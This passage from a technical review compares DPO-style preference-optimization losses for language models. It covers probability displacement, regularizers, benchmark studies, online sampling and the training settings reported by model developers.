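They interpret this as DPO with a β that adapts to each response. When the preferred response becomes less likely, $t_w$ falls and its effective coefficient $\beta/t_w$ rises, which they expect to counteract the drop in probability.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs at β = 0.01, updating a small set of added weights. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the original model.

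| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoids DPO's decline, and χPO avoids most of it. However, none of the three methods clearly improves on the starting model, and a model that had hardly changed would also score about 50%. After one epoch, all three scored nearly the same on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

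The preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the decline was much less likely to continue. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test, with Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO.

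The loss suggests an explanation other than the adaptive β. The table gives the loss at β = 0.01 when both log-probabilities drop by the same amount after the two responses have separated.

| Preferred log-ratio | Dispreferred log-ratio | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.683 | 0.679 | 0.622 |
| −2 | −4 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.123 |

Lowering both responses' log-probabilities by 2 leaves DPO's loss unchanged and raises χPO's slightly, but it cuts SquaredPO's by four fifths. In the middle row, SquaredPO pushes the dispreferred response down 22 times as hard as it pushes the preferred one up, which is the opposite of the rebalancing in DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift. The term $\log t_w / t_w$ in SquaredPO's loss peaks at $t_w = e$, so training starts to push the preferred response back down once it is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference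 model.

SquaredPO's gradient vanishes early, which probably limits the drift. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability, the loss reaches 0.01 when the dispreferred log-ratio is −4.6. DPO needs a margin of 460 for the same loss at this β. Pipano and colleagues used the same β for all methods, a standard value for DPO, and note that they did not tune it for SquaredPO. As with χPO, a comparison at equal distance from the reference model would show whether the new loss gives better results for the same amount of drift or only reduces the drift.

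### A trade-off that no choice of f removes

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, identify a different limit of these losses. They consider a reference model that already matches raters' preferences on some prompts but is far off on others. Ideally, training would improve the model on the second group and leave it unchanged on the first. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO, IPO and f-DPO with a convex $f$ cannot improve the model on the second group without making it worse on the first.

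Suppose raters prefer one of two answers 80% of the time, and the ideal model gives that answer 80% of the time. If the reference model is evenly split, DPO at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 4, which moves the model to exactly 80%. On another prompt where the reference model already gives the preferred answer 80% of the time, DPO still multiplies the odds by 4 and moves the model to 94%. Replacing the logarithm changes the size of this overshoot but cannot remove it, because the loss is lowest where $\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l) = \log 4$, and this difference is zero for a model that stays at its reference.

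The change to 94% makes the model worse only if its answers are meant to reflect the spread of opinion, which is how Hu and colleagues measure success. A trainer who wants the favored answer every time would welcome the change.

### Restraining the total probability

Another option is to add a penalty to the loss to stop probability from leaving the pair. Asadi and colleagues (2025) do this in *C2-DPO* with a constrained version of DPO. They also proved the $1/e$ result for DPO, which Pipano and colleagues later extended to other divergences.

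The form of such a constraint matters. Keeping the sum of the two probabilities constant is the most literal version, but it does little for long responses. In the earlier worked example, the reference model gives the pair a combined probability of about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, so even losing all of it would barely register in a penalty on the sum. Constraining the log-probabilities avoids this. If the two log-ratios must add up to zero, then

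$$h_w = \frac{h}{2}, \qquad h_l = -\frac{h}{2}$$

and any positive margin means that the preferred response has gained probability. This also puts a ceiling on the margin. A preferred response with a reference log-probability of −40 can gain at most 40 before its probability reaches 1, so the margin cannot exceed 80. The constraint still applies only to the pair, and holding to it strictly could push one particular wording much too high.

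*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) looks instead for a regularizer that DPO loses in the move from all possible comparisons to a finite dataset. A little algebra shows where one disappears. Let $z$ be the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, and $p$ the share of raters who prefer the first. The expected DPO loss on the two splits into

$$-\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) z \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log \sigma(z) - \log \sigma(-z)\big]$$

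The left-hand part raises the response that wins more often. The part in brackets doesn't depend on the labels and is smallest at $z = 0$, so it keeps the two implicit rewards close. If the loss covered every pair of possible responses, this part would link seen and unseen text. With a finite dataset, the loss covers only the labeled pairs, so nothing links those responses to the rest.

A trainer can restore the missing part without any labels from raters. The number of unseen responses makes this difficult, so the paper introduces a "hyper response" to make the loss tractable. Treating all text outside the pair as one response illustrates how grouping could help. In the earlier example with contradictory labels, a model that gives two seen responses probability 0.01 each and an unseen one 0.98 has the same DPO loss as its uniform reference. At β = 1, adding the bracketed part for a seen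 response against the unseen one raises the loss for that comparison from 0.69 to 2.30.

For long responses, though, all the responses outside the pair have a combined probability close to 1 both before and after training. The added part then mostly holds each seen response near its reference probability, which directly opposes displacement. But because it treats all other responses as a single group, it does not penalize probability moving from good answers to gibberish within that group.

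Detecting such a move requires text from outside the pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one method, SPO, that adds a KL term over the model's entire output distribution. A trainer would normally estimate this term from the model's own samples, which means generating text during training, a step DPO avoids. The term would also penalize a good new answer as heavily as a bad one with the same probability ratio to the reference model, because it doesn't measure quality.

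## Do the modified losses beat well-tuned DPO with better data?

Independent comparisons have found no modified loss that clearly and consistently beats plain DPO, and tuning a loss can change results more than switching to another loss. But the two main comparisons measure the quality of a model's answers and don't measure whether the preferred responses lose probability or where that probability goes.

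### Nineteen alternatives on one mathematics task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 other losses and found none significantly better. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each loss, on pairs made from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems. All runs used the same code, optimizer and data, and Li did not tune each loss separately. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19, to 0.0026.

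The table shows selected results. ORPO adds a comparison of the two responses' odds to an ordinary SFT loss. SimPO compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token and aims for a fixed gap between them. Neither uses a reference model.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
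| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7% | +1.0 | 0.49 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| APO | 48.1% | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

This does not show that the losses are equally good. With five runs per loss and a spread of about 2 points between runs, a difference must be about 7 points for a test at this threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li claims the same power for differences of 1 point, but the chance of detecting one is close to 1%. DPO-Positive, IPO and Cal-DPO, each designed to limit one of DPO's failures, all scored 2 to 4 points above it, which is consistent with a modest real benefit.

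SFT on GSM8K's own solutions reached 54.4% in the same setup, slightly more than ORPO. This suggests a simpler explanation for the top two results: ORPO and DPO-Positive may have done well here mainly because they make correct solutions more likely.

The spread between runs is hard to interpret. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss. Li traces this to a bug that made the code ignore the random seed when ordering the data.

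Rankings also changed with model size. IPO beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion DPO scored 83.9% and IPO 81.4%. SimPO went from last place at the smaller size to first at the larger, with 85.8%.

### Eight losses with tuned settings

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the losses before comparing them. They tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported each loss's best result. Every run started from an SFT model. The table shows win rates on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

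| Loss | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO (comparison only) | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-zero | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

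Plain DPO has the highest average mathematics score at both model sizes. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on ArenaHard, but each win rate has a margin of error of almost 2 points. On a simpler task, summarizing Reddit posts with a 3B model, training with any of the losses except ASFT produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in over 90% of comparisons.

The clearest pattern is that DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO each beat all four other losses on ArenaHard and on mathematics with the 14B model. These four depend on the difference between the two responses' scores, while the others also score each response by itself. If this grouping made no difference, the chance of the first four all beating the other four on one benchmark would be 1 in 70.

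Cal-DPO and APO-zero score responses separately to control their absolute likelihoods, but in these tests that control did not improve quality and may have reduced it. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a loss that uses only the difference between two responses' scores is unaffected when both rise or fall together, which leaves the model's capacity free for ordering difficult pairs. On this account, the freedom that allows displacement also makes the loss easier to fit. Their direct evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, and they leave open whether correcting a prompt's average score is useful in itself.

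They also tested forward KL, one of the alternative penalties described earlier. It averaged 26.7% on mathematics with the 7B model and 28.4% with the 14B model, both well below DPO.

Adding an SFT term to the preference stage hurt ORPO's performance in the study's tests. Starting from an SFT model, training with ORPO's comparison term alone gave a length-adjusted win rate of 24.1% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Adding the SFT term at the same weight lowered the win rate to 13.4%, though trainers usually give the SFT term much less weight when they add one to DPO. The study did not test DPO with an SFT term, DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift or χPO, which are among the main remedies for displacement.

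Tuning probably explains SimPO's poor result in Li's small model. Li set the target gap to 0.5 and β to 0.1, a ratio of 5, so the preferred response's average log-probability per token must be 5 higher than the rejected response's to reach the target. SimPO's developers recommend a ratio of 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best mathematics results with SimPO at β = 20, 200 times Li's value.

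### What benchmark scores can miss

A model can keep its score on a chat benchmark while becoming less safe. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard consist mostly of ordinary requests, so the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found would hardly affect a model's scores on them.

The way a benchmark generates answers can hide displacement too. For ArenaHard, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a temperature of 0, so the model always wrote its most likely next token. If training cuts a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 but it is still the most likely, the answer stays the same. A user who samples at a temperature of 1 would get a different token half the time.

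Multiple-choice tests are even less sensitive. Li ran the 1.5B models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test general knowledge and common sense. The trained models' average scores were within half a point of each other, although their GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points. These tests compare the probabilities of a few given answers. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.004 and the wrong one's from 0.3 to 0.003, the model still gets the question right, even though it would now almost never write either answer.

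Averages can also hide a severe loss on one task. In Yuan's study of company filings, routing accuracy fell by 30 points while extraction barely changed. If routing were one of 20 tasks in a suite and the other 19 did not change, the average would fall by only 1.5 points.

Finally, comparing the losses only at their best settings doesn't show how they perform at poor ones. In the experiments described earlier, χPO beat DPO only at poor settings, so a comparison of peak scores would not have shown its advantage.

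### How much can tuning do?

Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β coefficient to ASFT and ORPO, which originally had none, and tuned it. ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries rose by 43 points and ORPO's by 7. Among the tuned losses, the best and worst on that task were only about 5 points apart.

DPO's best β also varied widely between tasks and models. The last column gives the target margin, $1/(2\beta)$, at IPO's best β.

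| Task and model | Best β for DPO | Best learning rate for DPO | IPO's target margin at its best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 100 |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 500 |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 500 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 500 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 10 |
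| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.05 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 100 |

The losses that scored best on the chat benchmarks used very weak regularization. The best β for DPO was 10 to 33 times smaller than the common default of 0.1, so a comparison that fixes β at 0.1 can put DPO at a disadvantage. IPO's best target was a margin of 500, which is so high that it probably did little to constrain the model.

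Something else must then have kept these models from drifting too far, most likely the learning rate and the number of steps. A smaller β shrinks all the DPO gradients, but the runs used Adam, an optimizer that largely cancels that change because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A smaller β still delays the point at which DPO stops pushing on a pair. The pair's weight falls to half its starting value at a margin of 11 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 366 when β = 0.003. With a small β, each pair therefore keeps pushing the model at nearly full strength, and how far the model moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the length of the run. One epoch on UltraFeedback took only about 480 updates.

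A small β is therefore risky unless the run is short and the learning rate is low. In the χPO experiments, for example, DPO collapsed at β = 0.005. Yuan also cites Pollanen (2026), who varied β on a Llama model and found a correlation of −0.91 between margin size and performance on logic tasks.

Stopping early requires no extra training if the trainer saves checkpoints. As shown earlier, neither the training loss nor the validation loss reliably indicates when performance peaks, so the surest way to choose a checkpoint is to judge sampled answers from several of them.

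### Training on the model's own responses

Adding a model's own responses to the preference data during training makes it possible to label text that gains probability, which no loss on a fixed set of pairs can do. Tajwar and colleagues made an influential case for this approach in 2024. They found that sampling from the current model helps most when good responses are unlikely under the reference model, and that lowering the probability of bad responses adds to the benefit.

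Later theory supports the idea under ideal conditions. Shi, Song and colleagues, in their comparison of RLHF and DPO, study an online form of DPO with unlimited labels that reflect true preferences. In some pairs, both responses come from the current model. In the rest, one comes from a version slightly further from the reference than the current model, and the other from a version slightly closer to it. With the right mix of pairs, the gradient of online DPO approximates that of the full RLHF objective, including the KL penalty missing from ordinary DPO's loss.

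The approximation is poor when the implicit rewards are far from the true ones. Fresh samples also can't make up for a language model's inability to represent the best policy. Shi and colleagues construct an example of this in which online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO and worse than RLHF.

Online sampling suits IPO as well, because drawing both responses from the current model meets the independence condition in IPO's derivation. Calandriello and colleagues prove that training with online IPO is then a search for a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model beats on average according to the preference labels.

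Experiments have given mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' tests, DPO on the model's own responses worked well for safety but badly for competitive programming. Li compared DPO with a version of GRPO, which samples new solutions throughout training. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%, but GRPO used about eight times as much compute. At 0.5 billion, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO scored 34.0%. Li attributes the difference between model sizes to the larger model writing enough correct solutions to learn from. But GRPO also uses a different loss and reward from DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data.

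### Why fresh samples don't prevent the refusal collapse

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, both responses in each pair were sampled from the model being trained, and the refusal rate still fell sharply. Sampling from the model avoids the dispreferred responses with very low probability under the model, which cause the squeezing effect, but it doesn't make the two responses in a pair different. If a model usually refuses, two samples from it are usually both refusals, with similar wording and hidden embeddings, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

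Those researchers drew their pairs once, before training. Sampling new pairs during training would eventually produce compliant answers and label them as worse, but the correction could come late, because pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer are rare until the refusal rate has already fallen. They make up only 2% of pairs when the model refuses 99% of the time, 18% when it refuses 90% of the time, and half when it refuses 50% of the time.

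Sampling more responses per prompt helps. Eight samples from the model that refuses 99% of the time include at least one compliant answer 7.7% of the time, and a trainer can then pair that answer with a refusal. Using responses from other models also avoided the collapse in that experiment.

### Better answers or a bigger contrast?

The quality of the preferred response seems to matter more than that of the dispreferred one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) report that better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, however good or bad the dispreferred ones were. A larger contrast between the two helped mainly because it came with better preferred responses. They also argue that online DPO largely reduces to SFT on the preferred responses.

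Olmo 3, by contrast, reports that more SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B no longer improved the model and could make it worse. Pairing the same kind of answers with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B and training with DPO did improve it. The two findings are compatible if good preferred responses help until the model can write equally good ones itself, after which most of what it can still learn comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

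The SFT stage before DPO may need less data than trainers use. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1% to 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 conversations before applying each preference loss. With 10% of the conversations, the final models scored at least 95% as high on AlpacaEval 2 as they did with all of them.

### Treating close pairs separately

Chen, Chen and colleagues introduced comparison-based preference optimization (ComPO) in 2025 and extended it in September 2026. ComPO trains on pairs of similar responses in a separate stage instead of discarding them. It selects pairs in which the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model differ by at most 3. This is a crude test of similarity, since two unrelated answers can be equally likely.

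The method first trains with ordinary DPO on the other pairs. For the close pairs, it then repeats these steps:

- make 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer
- check whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely
- combine the changes into one direction, towards those that passed and away from those that failed
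- keep only the largest entries, about 1% for Mistral-7B, and take a step if more than 20% of the changes passed

A random change passes only if both log-probabilities move in the right direction, so widening the gap between them is not enough. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without close pairs | DPO without close pairs, then ComPO |
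|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Removing the close pairs made almost no difference to DPO. Either these pairs did little harm on general chat data, or the log-probability test missed the harmful ones. For Mistral-7B Instruct with more random changes per step, running ComPO after DPO scored 27.0% when the close pairs were kept in the DPO stage and 27.1% when they were removed. The gain therefore comes from the extra ComPO stage and not from removing close pairs from DPO.

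That gain is smaller than it looks in the table, where the 26.2% for Mistral-7B Instruct is the best of five runs. The mean was 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and ComPO beat DPO by 0.9 points on average. The same model's ArenaHard score fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5% with ComPO, which Chen and colleagues suggest may be because its answers were shorter.

Their evidence on displacement is one preference pair per model, with three training runs each. In the Llama run with the largest change, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the dispreferred one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the intended direction but tiny, and a single pair does not show what happens across a dataset.

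The 2026 extension of ComPO samples unlabeled answers from the current model to estimate how far it has moved from the reference, and takes smaller steps when it has moved far. Gemma-3-4B's win rate was 38.3% with DPO, 40.0% with the original ComPO and 42.1% with the smaller steps. Reusing batches that had previously passed the test raised it to 42.6%. The practical version uses a length-adjusted estimate of the distance and sets no firm limit on it, so the paper's guarantee for an exact KL constraint does not apply.

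### What developers report doing

Several developers report that they met these failures in practice and dealt with them through small changes to DPO and careful selection of pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, describes DPO with β = 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and an SFT term with a coefficient of 0.2. Meta says it added the SFT term to keep the desired format and to stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling.

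They also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the loss. The developers had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly, and these tokens have the shared-token problem described earlier: they appear in both responses, so DPO raises and lowers their probability at once. They also discarded pairs that raters considered similar and preferred recent pairs from their best models, which kept the data close to what the model being trained would write.

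NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes overfitting in which one metric improved while another got worse. NVIDIA added an SFT term with a weight between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, partly because the preference pairs did not come from the model being trained. That weight is much smaller than Llama 3's, but β was only 0.0003 to 0.003, which shrinks the gradient of the DPO loss as well. After DPO, NVIDIA ran three rounds of a method that matches the implicit reward gap to a reward model's gap, much like the distillation loss described earlier.

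*Tülu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, chose length-normalized DPO after comparing it with standard DPO and SimPO. Its developers trained for one epoch with β = 5 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 8B model and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for the 70B. For a 500-token response, that β corresponds to 0.01 on summed log-probabilities, within the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best on chat data.

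More recent open models differ more in their data than in their losses. Olmo 3 keeps length-normalized DPO with the contrasting pairs described above, while Ministral 3 uses pairs sampled from the current model. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (2025) is an exception because it uses a different loss, APO, which its developers chose because they considered its objective more stable. But they built their reasoning pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same two models that Olmo 3's developers used.
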